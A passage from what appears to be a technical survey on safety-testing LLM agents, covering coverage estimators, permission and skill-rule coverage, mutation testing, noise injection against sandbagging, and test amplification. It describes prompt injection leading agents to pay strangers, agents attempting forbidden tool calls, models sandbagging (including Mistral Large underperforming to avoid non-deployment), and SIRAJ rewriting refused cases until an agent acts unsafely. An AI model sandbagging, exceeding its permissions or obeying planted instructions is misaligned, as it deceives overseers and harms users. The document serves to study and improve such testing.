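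Suppose the suite produced 40 distinct paths, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The estimated total is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52 paths, so path coverage is 40/52, or 77 per cent.

Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the total. To see why, suppose a path appears *m* times on average when the tester runs the whole suite. If the runs are independent and the path is fairly rare, the chances of seeing it zero times, once and twice are close to e⁻ᵐ, *m*e⁻ᵐ and *m*²e⁻ᵐ/2. Adding these up over all paths gives the expected numbers of paths seen zero times, once and twice: F₀, F₁ and F₂. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

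F₁² ≤ F₀ × 2F₂, and therefore F₀ ≥ F₁² ÷ 2F₂

The two sides are equal only if every path is equally likely. Otherwise the formula underestimates the number of missing paths, and the coverage figure tends to be too high.

Chao1 can greatly overestimate coverage. Imagine an assistant with 19 common paths, 32 that each appear once per test on average, and 1,000 rare ones that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing in any one test. A typical test would see about 40 paths, 12 of them once and 6 twice, as in the example. Chao1 would again put coverage at about 77 per cent, but the true figure would be under 4 per cent, and the rare paths may be the ones that matter for safety.

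The same counts can be used more reliably to estimate the chance that the next run will follow a path no test has seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of paths seen once divided by the number of runs. If the suite had 200 runs and 12 paths were seen once, the chance is about 12/200, or 6 per cent. The estimate remains good for the assistant with 1,000 rare paths.

Path coverage can also move in the wrong direction, as Bhardwaj notes. If the next run follows a new path, the number of paths seen rises to 41, but the estimated total rises to 55, so coverage falls to 74 per cent. If the next run instead repeats a path seen once before, coverage rises to 82 per cent although the tester has found nothing new. Chao1 also assumes that the runs are a random sample. If a tester writes one test for each of many unusual requests, many paths will appear only once because of how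 the tester built the suite, not because of how the assistant behaves in use.

### Permissions and delegations

Developers often divide a task among several agents. Suppose the bank splits its assistant into three: a coordinator that receives the request, a payments agent that may call `find_payee` and `transfer_money`, and a messages agent that may call `read_messages` and `send_email`. All other pairings of agent and tool are forbidden. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, derive four coverage measures from a design like this:

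- agents that ran ÷ agents that a request can reach (3 in this example);
- allowed agent–tool pairs used ÷ all allowed pairs (4);
- forbidden pairs with a recorded attempt or refusal ÷ all forbidden pairs (8);
- delegations from one agent to another that took place ÷ all permitted delegations (2).

One payment to Dana can cover all three agents, all four allowed pairs and both delegations. A payment to a stranger covers the same nine items, because the payments agent may call `transfer_money` for any recipient. Neither run covers a forbidden pair. The absence of a forbidden call doesn't count as coverage, since a test that never tried to make the messages agent move money is no evidence that the restriction works.

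Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the measures to ten small public systems with 49 agents and 47 tools. For each item, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a user request meant to produce it, without naming the tool or agent. It had up to five attempts, with feedback from the trace. The same model ran the agents, and the tools were stand-ins that only recorded calls. The requests produced 45 of the 65 allowed pairs (69 per cent) and 31 of the 41 delegations (76 per cent). The abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, which don't match the paper's inventory of the ten systems.

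Most misses involved agents that a request could reach only through several delegations, or agents with overlapping jobs. One system accounted for 11 of the 20 missed pairs. Many of those were delegations that the analysis had listed as tools but the test software could not call, so part of the gap came from the list rather than the testing.

The requests also led agents to attempt 23 of the 248 forbidden calls. In one case, a request for recent viral posts led a social media agent to try a web search it was not permitted to make. These findings are useful, but they make an odd coverage score because the experiment counted a forbidden call as covered only if an agent attempted it. An agent that always respected its limits would score zero, and full coverage would require agents to attempt every forbidden call. For the other 225 calls, the experiment shows only that five attempts by a small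 model did not produce a violation in a single run.

### Rules in written skills

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) takes its list from the written instructions in an agent's skills. A language model turns each skill into rules with a condition and a required action, and people correct the result. A rule for the banking assistant might be "when paying someone for the first time, the agent shall ask the user to confirm". A run covers this rule if the assistant pays someone new. The run then passes if the assistant asked for confirmation and fails if it didn't.

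skill coverage = rule–run pairs in which the condition arose ÷ all rule–run pairs

If an agent must get confirmation before paying a new payee, a test in which it pays without confirmation increases coverage, as it should, because the test has shown what the agent does when the rule applies.

Tan and colleagues extracted 4,283 rules from the 202 skills in a benchmark of 87 tasks, then examined three runs of each task with five combinations of agent and model. Average coverage ranged from 38.66 to 45.51 per cent of the rules. Combinations that completed more tasks didn't always cover more rules. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 53 per cent of the tasks and covered 39 per cent of the rules, while OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 33 per cent and covered 44 per cent. An LLM judge decided whether each rule was covered, and it disagreed with people on 41 of 359 sampled cases (11 per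 cent), so differences of a few points between combinations mean little.

The pass and fail verdicts matter more for safety. The judge found that agents followed only 73.3 per cent of the rules that applied, even in runs that completed the task. When the researchers emphasised the broken rules in the skills and reran the failed tasks, an average of 16 per cent succeeded. However, they report no reruns with the original skills, and some tasks chosen for having failed once would probably have succeeded the second time anyway.

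### A chess program with a hidden fault

A program can run the same code but behave very differently depending on its state. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, tested this using a small chess program with a deliberate fault that lets a knight move off the edge of the board and overwrite part of the program's memory. To trigger the fault, a player has to make a series of legal moves that clear a path for the knight, then ask the program to display the board.

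The researchers, at UC San Diego and UC Riverside, built a fuzzer called ASA-Fuzz. Language models read the program's code, choose which facts describe its state (here, the position of every piece and whose turn it is) and write functions that generate legal moves. ASA-Fuzz keeps inputs that lead to a new state, whereas AFL++, a conventional fuzzer, keeps inputs that reach new code.

After two hours, AFL++ had covered about 470 transitions between blocks of code, compared with about 450 for ASA-Fuzz. But ASA-Fuzz had reached over 100,000 board positions, 929 times as many as AFL++. Its inputs typically contained about 25 effective moves, while those from AFL++ contained about three. Yin and colleagues think AFL++'s extra coverage came mostly from code that rejects bad moves.

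The comparison favours ASA-Fuzz because the fuzzer searched for new board positions and the researchers scored it by counting them. They don't report whether any of the fuzzers triggered the fault. The program is not a language-model agent, but a simulated bank has the same property. It runs the same code to send the first payment and the fiftieth, but the balance, the payees and any unfinished transfers are different.

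### Does more coverage find more unsafe behaviour?

All these measures depend on the assumption that a suite with more coverage will find more faults. Bhardwaj states this as a formal proposition that, under "mild regularity conditions", a suite with at least as much coverage as another on all five measures should find at least as many faults on average. Bhardwaj cites the paper's experiments as support, but they measured token counts, cost, speed and whether the software recorded every trace. They didn't compare the faults found at different levels of coverage.

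A simple example shows how the assumption can fail. Suite A contains 100 varied, harmless requests and covers 40 paths. Suite B consists of 100 runs of the request to pay Dana, all with the same planted instruction in the inbox, and covers three paths. If the instruction misleads the assistant on 5 per cent of runs, Suite B has a 99 per cent chance of finding an unsafe payment. Suite A will never find one because none of its inboxes contains a planted instruction.

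Properly testing the assumption would require running many suites of the same size on the same agent, measuring each suite's coverage, and counting the distinct unsafe behaviours it finds. The suites need to be the same size because a larger suite usually has more coverage and more chances to find a failure. Bhardwaj, Tan and colleagues did not make this comparison, and neither did Kahani and Bagherzadeh in their coverage study.

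The evidence for the harness is better. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that targets uncovered code which depends on the model's output. Its gain in line coverage was 76 per cent larger than the strongest rival generator's, and its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs, compared with two for the best rival. The number of bugs found rose far more than coverage did, so the generator's more realistic test set-ups probably mattered as well. When the researchers planted faults to check the developers' own tests, about a quarter of the faults went undetected even though the tests executed the code containing them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, likewise warn that tests with full structural coverage can miss realistic faults.

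### Guiding a search or declaring it finished

Coverage is easier to use in a fuzzer, where it only guides the choice of which input to change next. That choice doesn't require an estimate of how many tool sequences exist, so the problems with Chao1 don't arise. The fuzzer VeriGrey achieved fewer attacker goals without its feedback from tool sequences, which is evidence that this kind of coverage helps a search.

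A developer who offers 77 per cent coverage as a reason to release an agent is making a much stronger claim. It holds only if the list includes the dangerous situations and each one is run enough times to detect a problem. No list can be complete, because, as *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out, the space of possible unsafe interactions is unbounded. A coverage target also gives the team a reason to write whatever tests raise the score, such as the penny payment.

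Gaps in coverage support firmer conclusions than coverage itself. If no test has made a policy guard block a call, the suite can't show that the guard works. If no run has involved a new payee, the suite contains no evidence about the rule on confirming new payees. A list of such gaps is more useful to a developer than a percentage, because each one suggests a test to write.

### What one visit to a path proves

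Executing a branch of `approve` once shows what it does with that input, and it will do the same next time. One run of an agent along a path shows that the path is possible. If the run was unsafe, it also proves that the agent can act unsafely. If the run was safe, it proves very little. With 95 per cent confidence, a single clean run only rules out unsafe rates above 95 per cent. (AgentAssay's Wilson interval, which is a rough approximation for one run, would put the limit at 79 per cent.)

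Of the 40 paths in the banking example, 12 had one visit and 6 had two. If the tester counted a path as covered only after three visits, coverage would fall from 77 to 42 per cent. Even then, three visits without unsafe behaviour would only rule out unsafe rates above 63 per cent.

Visiting a path more often can take many runs because the model's output determines which path the assistant follows. If the assistant follows a certain path on 1 per cent of runs, a tester needs about 29,900 runs to see it 299 times, the number of clean runs required to put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the unsafe rate for that path. A suite of 100 runs has a 63 per cent chance of covering the path at all. If there are 20 such paths, the suite will cover about 13 of them, and repeating it will cover a partly different set. An agent's coverage therefore varies between repeats, just as its pass rate does, so a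 tester who reports it should include the number of runs and the number of visits to each path.

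## Would the safety tests notice if the agent were made less safe?

Even a test suite with high coverage may miss failures in the cases it covers. Mutation testing checks for this by running the suite on mutants, which are copies of the agent that have each been made less safe in one known way. If a mutant gets the same test results as the original, the suite would probably also miss the same change if a developer made it by accident.

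One mutant of the banking assistant could lack the instruction never to pay people the user hasn't named. Another could have a harness that no longer blocks such payments, and a third could run on an older model. If all three pass the safety tests, the original's passing them is little evidence that it is safe.

### What to change

AgentAssay has twelve mutation operators, which are rules for making mutants. Bhardwaj divides them into four classes:

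| Class | What the operators do | Example for the banking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text, delete an instruction | delete "Never pay anyone the user has not named" |
| Tools | remove a tool, reorder the list of tools, add misleading text to a description | remove `find_payee` |
| Model | use a different model of similar ability, or an older or weaker version | use last year's model |
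| Context | cut the context short, add irrelevant passages, reorder it | show only the first half of each message |

Many of these changes should not make the agent less safe. Bhardwaj notes that a well-designed agent should cope with a synonym in its instructions, so "killing" that mutant should not count in a test suite's favor. The context operators change what the agent reads, so they are closer to a fuzzer's input mutation. AgentAssay's definition of an agent includes the code that controls it, but none of the twelve operators changes that code, so none would remove the harness rule about strangers. To learn about safety, a tester would have to add mutants that remove protections or grant permissions, and report their score separately.

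### When a different result counts as a kill

One different answer is enough to kill a mutant of `approve`. An agent's answers vary anyway, so AgentAssay runs the original and the mutant many times. The suite kills the mutant if any of these holds on at least one scenario:

- the verdict changes;
- the pass rates differ by at least a chosen minimum, and the difference is statistically significant;
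- a statistical test finds a different distribution of outputs or of features of the trace, such as its length.

The second condition is the most useful for safety, but it requires many runs. Suppose deleting the instruction about strangers raises the rate of unsafe payments from 1 to 5 per cent. Detecting this increase reliably takes about 308 runs of each version, according to AgentAssay's formula. Testing 50 such mutants on one scenario would take nearly 16,000 runs. Bhardwaj proposes using only the most effective 30 per cent of operators and halving the runs with sequential testing, which would reduce the total by 85 per cent. But most of that reduction comes from leaving out the other operators, so the tests would not be checked against the kinds of fault those operators introduce.

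The first condition is too easy to meet because it counts a change from pass to "inconclusive". With Bhardwaj's minimum pass rate of 85 per cent, the result of a single run in 200 can decide between those two verdicts. Two batches of 200 runs from an unchanged agent with a true pass rate of 90 per cent will get different verdicts about half the time. Requiring a change from pass to fail would remove nearly all of these false kills. The third condition would kill a mutant that only writes shorter emails, which does not show that the suite can detect unsafe payments.

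### From planted faults to real ones

A mutation score matters only if tests that catch planted faults also catch real ones. AgentAssay has a theorem about this. If a suite kills a share τ of the mutants, the probability that it detects a real regression is at least

τ × (1 − e^(−d/d₀))

where *d* is the size of the regression's effect on behaviour and *d*₀ is the average effect of one mutation. A suite that kills 80 per cent of mutants would therefore have at least a 51 per cent chance of detecting a regression as large as a typical mutation.

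The theorem assumes a form of the coupling effect in which any real regression breaks down into a series of simple mutations. The proof then treats killing any one of those mutations separately as detecting the whole regression. But the suite only runs the agent with all the changes together, and one change can hide another. Suppose a developer accidentally deletes the rule about strangers and also cuts off the ends of long messages. If the tests plant their instructions at the end of long messages, the assistant never sees them and passes, though a short message could still mislead it in real use.

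The proof also assumes that the kills are roughly independent, but they may not be. For example, if no test contains a planted instruction, the suite will miss every mutant that is dangerous only when one is present.

The theorem's 51 per cent depends on the coupling effect, which no one appears to have tested for agents. Bhardwaj acknowledges that it has not been validated at scale for them, and AgentAssay's mutation experiment reports no mutation scores. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes the same gap for self-driving cars, where accidents often come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) argues that even if tests for simple coding slips also catch complex ones, they may not catch errors in a program's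 scientific meaning. An agent paying the wrong person is a similar error, because every line of code and every tool call can be valid.

### Ten workflows and 1,084 mutants

Kahani and Bagherzadeh did measure mutation scores, using the ten small multi-agent systems from their coverage study. Their fourteen operators each change one item in a system's design:

| Family | Changes |
|---|---|
| Delegation | remove, redirect, reverse or add a handoff between agents |
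| Tools | take a tool from an agent, swap it for another, make it fail, rename it |
| Restrictions | allow a forbidden tool, forbid an allowed one, delete a restriction |
| Agents and instructions | remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, clear an agent's instructions |

In the three-agent version of the banking assistant, one mutant would allow the messages agent to call `transfer_money`.

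Kahani and Bagherzadeh scored each suite by three criteria. A structural kill requires a change in the tools the agent uses, the handoffs it makes or the restrictions it encounters. An outcome kill requires a change in whether the agent completes the task or in the order of its steps. Even a harmless change of order counts, so the name is a little misleading. A safety kill requires the mutant to complete a tool call that the original design forbids.

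The study compared four test suites. The reference suite has one request for each of the 403 structural items in the ten designs, including the 248 forbidden pairings of agent and tool. The random suite is a 10 per cent sample of the reference suite. The developer suite covers the agents within two handoffs of the start, and those agents' tools. The task-success suite has one request aimed at each agent and another for each agent that has a tool. The other three suites are simple stand-ins for common practice, not suites that real teams wrote.

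The operators generated 1,873 mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran 1,084 of them three times on each relevant test, which took 29,601 agent runs. GPT-4.1 mini again ran the agents and wrote the requests. The table shows the share of killable mutants that each suite killed.

| Suite | Structure (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010) | Safety (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Task-success | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
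| Random | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The task-success suite caught 89 of the 177 safety-relevant mutants, and the developer suite, the best of the three stand-ins, caught 99. So a team that relied on this kind of test would miss nearly half of the changes that let an agent do something forbidden.

The reference suite scores 100 per cent by construction, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant as killable only if at least one test in that suite killed it. They present it only as a reference point. This rule also raises the other suites' scores. For example, 126 mutants allowed an agent to use a forbidden tool, but ten of them don't count towards the safety score because no test led the agent to use it. Counting those ten as missed would lower the developer suite's score to 52.9 per cent and the task-success suite's to 47.6 per cent. The reference suite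 also has many more tests than the others, which gives it more chances to find a fault of any kind.

### Why added power goes unnoticed

The suites were much better at noticing when an agent lost an ability than when it gained one. These are the outcome scores for five of the operators:

| Change | Developer | Task-success | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a tool from an agent | 100% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
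| Forbid an allowed tool | 96.8% | 65.1% | 61.9% |
| Allow a forbidden tool | 61.6% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| Clear an agent's instructions | 37.8% | 32.4% | 27.0% |
| Delete a restriction | 28.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% |

If the payments agent loses `transfer_money`, it will fail the next test that requires it to pay Dana. But the messages agent can still read and send messages after gaining `transfer_money`, so it will pass every test of its ordinary work. Only a test that gives it a reason to move money could reveal the added tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain the lowest scores in the table the same way. Those scores are for deleted restrictions, which the three ordinary suites detected only 19 to 28 per cent of the time.

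That explanation fits newly allowed tools better than deleted restrictions. The paper says in one place that lifting a restriction can let a blocked call through, but elsewhere that a tool stays uncallable unless the design also allows it. The results fit the second description, since deleting a restriction never produced a safety kill. Those mutants may have been hard to detect partly because they had so little effect. Allowing a forbidden tool clearly gives the agent more power, and the three suites detected that change 49 to 62 per cent of the time.

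Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that all three ordinary suites would score zero on safety with a better-behaved model that never attempted a forbidden call on its own. The extra permission would still be dangerous, because a planted message might later persuade the agent to use it. A safety suite therefore has to include tests that tempt each agent to exceed its permissions, as the reference suite does.

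*Text2NGAC* (2026) found the same blind spot in a system that uses language models to turn written access rules into a machine-readable policy. One part of its verifier based every check on a sentence in the written rules, so when the researchers added permissions that no sentence mentioned, it had no check for them. Those mutants were undetectable until the researchers changed the verifier. For a real agent, comparing the old and new lists of permissions is an easy safeguard that reveals every addition without running the agent, though a person still has to decide whether each addition was intended.

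### Kills that happen by chance

To allow for random variation, Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran the original agent three times on each test and took the majority result. A test killed a mutant if at least two of the mutant's three runs differed from that result. This reduces the effect of chance, but by less than one might expect.

Suppose a "mutant" is an exact copy of the original, and that any run has a 20 per cent chance of differing from the usual trace. The chance that at least two of three runs differ is

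3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

A single test would therefore kill the copy 10.4 per cent of the time. But a suite kills a mutant if any of its tests does, so with ten independent tests the chance of a false kill is

1 − 0.896¹⁰ ≈ 0.67

If this suite were given 50 mutants it could not detect, it would still kill about 33 by chance and report a mutation score of 67 per cent. The study ran the equivalent of about nine tests on each mutant, so the example is realistic in that respect, but the 20 per cent is an assumption. The paper says it reports the remaining rate of chance kills, but it gives no figure.

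Reusing the original's results is also risky, because if the majority result of its three runs on a test happened to be unusual, that test could kill every mutant that behaved normally.

More repeats help if one trace is clearly the most common. With nine runs and a majority of five, the false-kill rate in the example falls from 67 to 18 per cent. But if the most common trace appears in only 40 per cent of runs, the chance that a single test kills an exact copy rises from 65 per cent with three runs to 73 per cent with nine. The tester then needs to compare something that varies less between runs, such as who received money.

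The safety scores don't have this problem. The original harness blocks every forbidden call, so one completed call proves that the mutation made a difference, and a safety kill shouldn't require a majority of runs. If the messages agent uses its new power on 30 per cent of runs, a set of three runs has a 66 per cent chance of revealing it at least once, but only a 22 per cent chance of revealing it at least twice.

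False kills also occur in ordinary software and neural networks. *FlakiMe* (2019) describes how a test that sometimes fails on unchanged software can appear to kill a mutant. With neural networks, the problem starts in training, because randomness can make two networks trained in the same way behave differently. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) warns that a different output may come from this randomness rather than the mutation.

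*A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) measured how often unmodified networks are mistaken for mutants. An existing method that compared groups of networks statistically made this mistake in 6 per cent of tests. Testers could run the same control on an agent by including several unchanged copies among the mutants. If the suite "kills" 20 per cent of the copies, a mutation score of 60 per cent is much weaker evidence that it can detect real changes.

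A tester can also score each mutant with a probability instead of a yes or no. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) calculates a killing probability, the share of repeated trainings in which a test kills the mutant, and *MuFF* (2025) also argues for a probabilistic definition of killing. For an agent, the tester would run the suite repeatedly on each mutant and report how often the suite raised an alarm, next to the same figure for the unchanged copies.

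### Mutants that make no difference

Some mutants should survive because they behave the same as the original. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's airline customer service system, for example, two specialist agents have the same instructions, so swapping them changes nothing. Bhardwaj defines an agent mutant as equivalent if its outputs have exactly the same distribution as the original's on every possible input. No finite set of tests can establish this, so AgentAssay presumes that a mutant is equivalent if repeated runs on several scenarios show no significant difference.

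That presumption can hide the faults that matter most. Suppose the assistant pays a stranger on 0.5 per cent of runs when the rule about strangers is deleted, and never does so otherwise. There is a 61 per cent chance that 100 runs will include no such payment, and the tester may then drop the mutant from the count. Bhardwaj acknowledges that dropping mutants in this way inflates the score. If a suite kills 30 of 50 mutants and the tester presumes that the other 20 are equivalent, the score rises from 60 to 100 per cent with no improvement in the tests.

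A mutant can also survive because the agent has two protections. If the banking assistant loses its instruction about strangers, the harness still blocks the payment, and an end-state check finds nothing wrong. If it loses only the harness rule, the model may still follow the instruction. Each mutant looks harmless, but an assistant that lost both protections could pay a stranger. Counting blocked attempts would help detect the first mutant, and calling the harness with a script would expose the second. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made only one change at a time and left combinations to future work.

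Shin suggests sorting surviving mutants by whether tests kill them weakly or not at all. A test weakly kills a mutant if the car's steering or speed changes, and strongly kills it if the car breaks a safety rule that the original kept. A mutant that no test weakly kills is probably equivalent to the original, while one that is only weakly killed is a target for new safety tests. By analogy, an assistant that looks up Dana twice would be weakly killed, and one that pays a stranger would be strongly killed. Shin's paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. Its rule is probably too strict for agents, because a second look-up might never lead to harm, however many tests someone wrote.

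### Mutating the code that enforces the rules

Classical mutation testing works much better on the code that decides whether a tool call may go ahead, because that code gives the same answer every time. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a system of this kind that Shaw also built. Oathpost checks each request with two separately written policy engines and refuses to decide if they disagree. The unmodified system gave identical results whenever Shaw repeated the tests, so one run per mutant was enough.

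Shaw made 350 mutants of the engines and the code they share, and 343 of them loaded. In 228 of those (66 per cent), the engines disagreed on at least one test case, so the real system would have refused such requests. Another 86 (25 per cent) passed every test case. Some of these 86 behaved the same as the original code, so the tests missed at most 25 per cent of the faults.

Having two engines does not protect against a fault in code that both use. Metamorphic tests have the same weakness when an agent is wrong every time. Of the 108 mutants of the shared code, 38 survived, and the tests caught five others only because a person had written down the correct answer. Adding 1,360 generated cases without expected answers raised the number of engine mutants that the tests flagged only from 243 to 249.

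Shaw also tested the code that passes requests to the engines. In one experiment, this code dropped a tool call's arguments before requesting a decision. Comparing the answers exposed the fault in 120 of 217 cases. In the other 97, the missing arguments did not affect the answer, and the tests detected the fault only because they also compared the request with what the agent had asked for. Without that comparison, the fault could have remained hidden until a policy change made the arguments matter. Of 149 mutants of this code, 73 survived. Some of the survivors deleted the record of the authority an agent was acting on, which pointed to a real gap in the tests.

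A small test suite can be enough to show that the main protections work. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) made five mutants of their own control system by switching off a different safety mechanism in each. Two of these mechanisms were the check on whether an action was authorised and the record that stops the system from repeating a completed action. All 43 tests passed on the original, and between 2 and 15 failed on each mutant. Waghmare and Sufi caution that five hand-picked mutants can't show that the suite is adequate. Their experiment used scripted requests and no language model, so it didn't measure how often an agent would attempt a forbidden action. For the banking assistant, the first mutant to try should be the one without the harness rule, which would take minutes to test.

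### Adding noise to the model

A tester with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can alter the model itself. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* to find models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Random changes to the weights normally make a model worse. If the model is sandbagging, though, the changes may disrupt the sandbagging before they destroy the underlying ability, and its score will rise.

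The experiment added random noise at 100 increasing strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were trying to do well, and between 1.18 and 10.29 for models that were told or trained to underperform. All the models were open and are now old.

In one test, Mistral Large acted as an agent and found a note in its files saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It had not been told to underperform. Adding noise multiplied its score by 1.5, compared with 1.08 when the note said it would not be deployed if it did badly. Each figure comes from a single measurement.

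Noise can produce a large ratio without recovering a hidden ability. For example, a model that deliberately chooses wrong answers might score 5 per cent on questions with four options. Noise that made it guess at random would raise that to about 25 per cent, a ratio of 5. Random guessing can't easily explain the gains, including Mistral Large's, on mathematics problems without answer options.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that outside testers of closed models cannot use the method, because it needs access to the weights. But testing from the outside can fail badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to imitate weaker ones, and a second team, relying mainly on prompts and transcripts, correctly classified only one of five.

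Noise injection and mutation testing both compare a model with damaged copies. Tice and colleagues trusted the test and used the copies to learn about the model, whereas in mutation testing, the tester already knows what is wrong with each copy and uses it to learn about the tests. A rise in a noisy model's score would therefore not show that the bank's safety suite could detect a missing rule about strangers.

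## Can a few known failures be grown into a larger test suite?

Suppose the user asks the banking assistant to pay a friend, Dana Reyes, £40, but the payee list also contains a former landlord with the same name. `find_payee` returns both accounts, and the assistant pays the landlord because that account comes first. The developers might respond by listing the most recently paid account first. The original test would then pass, but the assistant would still pay the wrong person whenever the user had paid the landlord more recently. Variations of the original test would expose this flaw, and test amplification generates them automatically.

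### From unit tests to agents

*Automatic Test Improvement with DSpot* (Danglot, Vera-Pérez and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that generates new unit tests for Java programs from existing ones. DSpot removes a test's expected results and changes its inputs, for example by halving a number. It then runs the program and records what happens as the new expected result. It keeps the new test if it raises the mutation score. DSpot improved 26 of 40 test classes from ten open-source projects, and the projects' developers accepted 13 of the 19 changes the researchers proposed.

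Recording current behaviour helps detect later changes in a program that already works. But if `approve` had `<` where it should have `<=`, DSpot would record "refuse" as the right answer for a payment of exactly the balance. With the banking assistant, it would record the payment to the landlord as correct. Safety tests for an agent therefore need an oracle that doesn't come from the agent's own behaviour.

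DSpot also runs each new test three times and discards it if it fails even once, because it treats varying results as a defect in the test. For an agent, that variation may be what the tester needs to find. If the assistant pays the landlord on 10 per cent of runs, there is a 27 per cent chance that a useful test will fail at least once in three runs and be discarded.

Danglot and colleagues note in their survey of the field that amplification can produce too many tests, some of them invalid. Both problems also arise with agents.

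### Varying one failure

A tester can vary the failure with the two Danas in several ways:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| User | a club treasurer pays a referee called Dana Reyes |
| Wording | "Dana Reyes covered dinner. Can you settle the £40?" |
| Tool chain | the assistant has to find the amount in a message before it looks up the payee |
| Starting state | the user paid the landlord last week and has never paid the friend |
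| Risk | the user wants a bank statement emailed to Dana, so a wrong choice leaks private data |

Varying five features of a known failure, with five options for each, would give 3,125 combinations. Many would test nearly the same thing, and some would be invalid, so the tester has to filter them out.

Each generated scenario must have a set-up that works. Ma and colleagues run each set-up in isolation and drop the scenarios where it fails. The assistant must also be able to do the task safely, for example by reading a message that shows which Dana paid for dinner or by asking a simulated user. The original fault must still be possible, so the new payee list needs at least two Danas. The oracle must also change with the scenario. If the user asks for a statement instead of a payment, the end-state check must inspect the outbox.

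To find duplicates, the tester should compare what could go wrong, not how the request is worded. In SafeAudit, a system for auditing safety benchmarks, Chen and colleagues label each case by how the error enters, at which stage it occurs, and what distinguishes the right choice from the wrong one. For the original failure, the labels would be ambiguity, the execution stage, and a person's identity. Changing £40 to £45 leaves all three the same, so the tester can drop that version. If the friend closes the account after the assistant has looked it up, the error comes from stale information instead, so the case is worth keeping.

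A new test can also fail in the same way as the original for a different reason. If a variant includes a planted instruction and the assistant pays a stranger, the tester has found a failure, but it doesn't show whether the assistant still confuses payees. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, measured this problem in software for self-driving cars. They used language models to vary 30 known failures and reviewed 180 of the new scenarios by hand. The car broke at least one driving rule or got stuck in 94 of them. Only 65 of the 180 (36 per cent) clearly preserved the original cause, and another 34 were borderline.

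Cao and colleagues had given the models a written account of each failure's cause. When the models received only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure, 53 of 180 scenarios preserved the cause, compared with 65 when they had the written account. This difference was not statistically significant, but it became significant when borderline cases were also counted (80 against 99). The study tested self-driving software, not an LLM agent, but its result is a reason to check the cause of each failure before adding a variant to a regression suite.

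### Larger suites from SIRAJ, VERA and ForesightSafety-SAGE

Recent systems generate hundreds or thousands of agent scenarios. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* is the closest to amplification in the original sense, because it starts from complete tests that people wrote. Experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk. GPT-5.4 expanded each set of seven into 100 candidates, Claude Opus 4.7 helped score them, and a selection step kept 60 while limiting how many had similar subjects or tools. Adding the seven expert-written scenarios gives 67 for each risk and 1,072 in total.

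*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of the agent's tools and a list of risk categories. For each category, a language model lists six specific harms and writes five test cases for each harm. The model sees the earlier cases for the same harm, and each new case must use a different sequence of tools or differ in whether the environment contains an attacker. For 16 agents with four risk categories each, this produces 1,920 seed cases.

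Each group of 30 cases had 28.4 distinct tool sequences on average, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote 30 cases independently in one step. The benchmark Agent-SafetyBench had 5.8, mostly because it is smaller. When Zhou and colleagues cut their suite to 429 cases, the benchmark's size, the average fell to 6.6. They also report 2.5 times as many distinct harms as the one-step method. That gain depends on requesting more harms than the six SIRAJ requested in the main experiment, since the one-step method's 30 cases already contained 6.7 on average.

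These tool sequences are GPT-5's predictions, not records of what the agents did. When Zhou and colleagues checked unsafe runs by a GPT-5-mini agent, 63.5 per cent had followed the whole predicted sequence.

SIRAJ then rewrites cases that the agent handled safely, using the traces of earlier attempts as feedback. With DeepSeek-R1 as the rewriting model, three rounds made a GPT-5 agent act unsafely on 52.2 per cent of the cases it had initially refused, compared with 45.7 per cent for three independent rewrites. Zhou and colleagues set the GPT-5 agent to its lowest level of reasoning, so it might have resisted more of the rewrites at a higher level.

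*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a system that combines categories instead of varying examples. A language model extracted 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments, such as email or banking, from about 800 papers, giving 286,440 possible combinations. VERA sampled ten environments for each pairing of a risk with an attack method. Filtering left 39,078 candidate goals, of which 1,600 became complete tests, so the final suite can include at most 17 per cent of these pairings.

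Each VERA test comes with a script that recreates its starting state and a program that checks for the specified harm. This makes the tests easy to repeat, but the same kind of model writes both the script and the program. If that kind of model misunderstands a bank's rules, for example, the error could appear in both the simulated accounts and the check.

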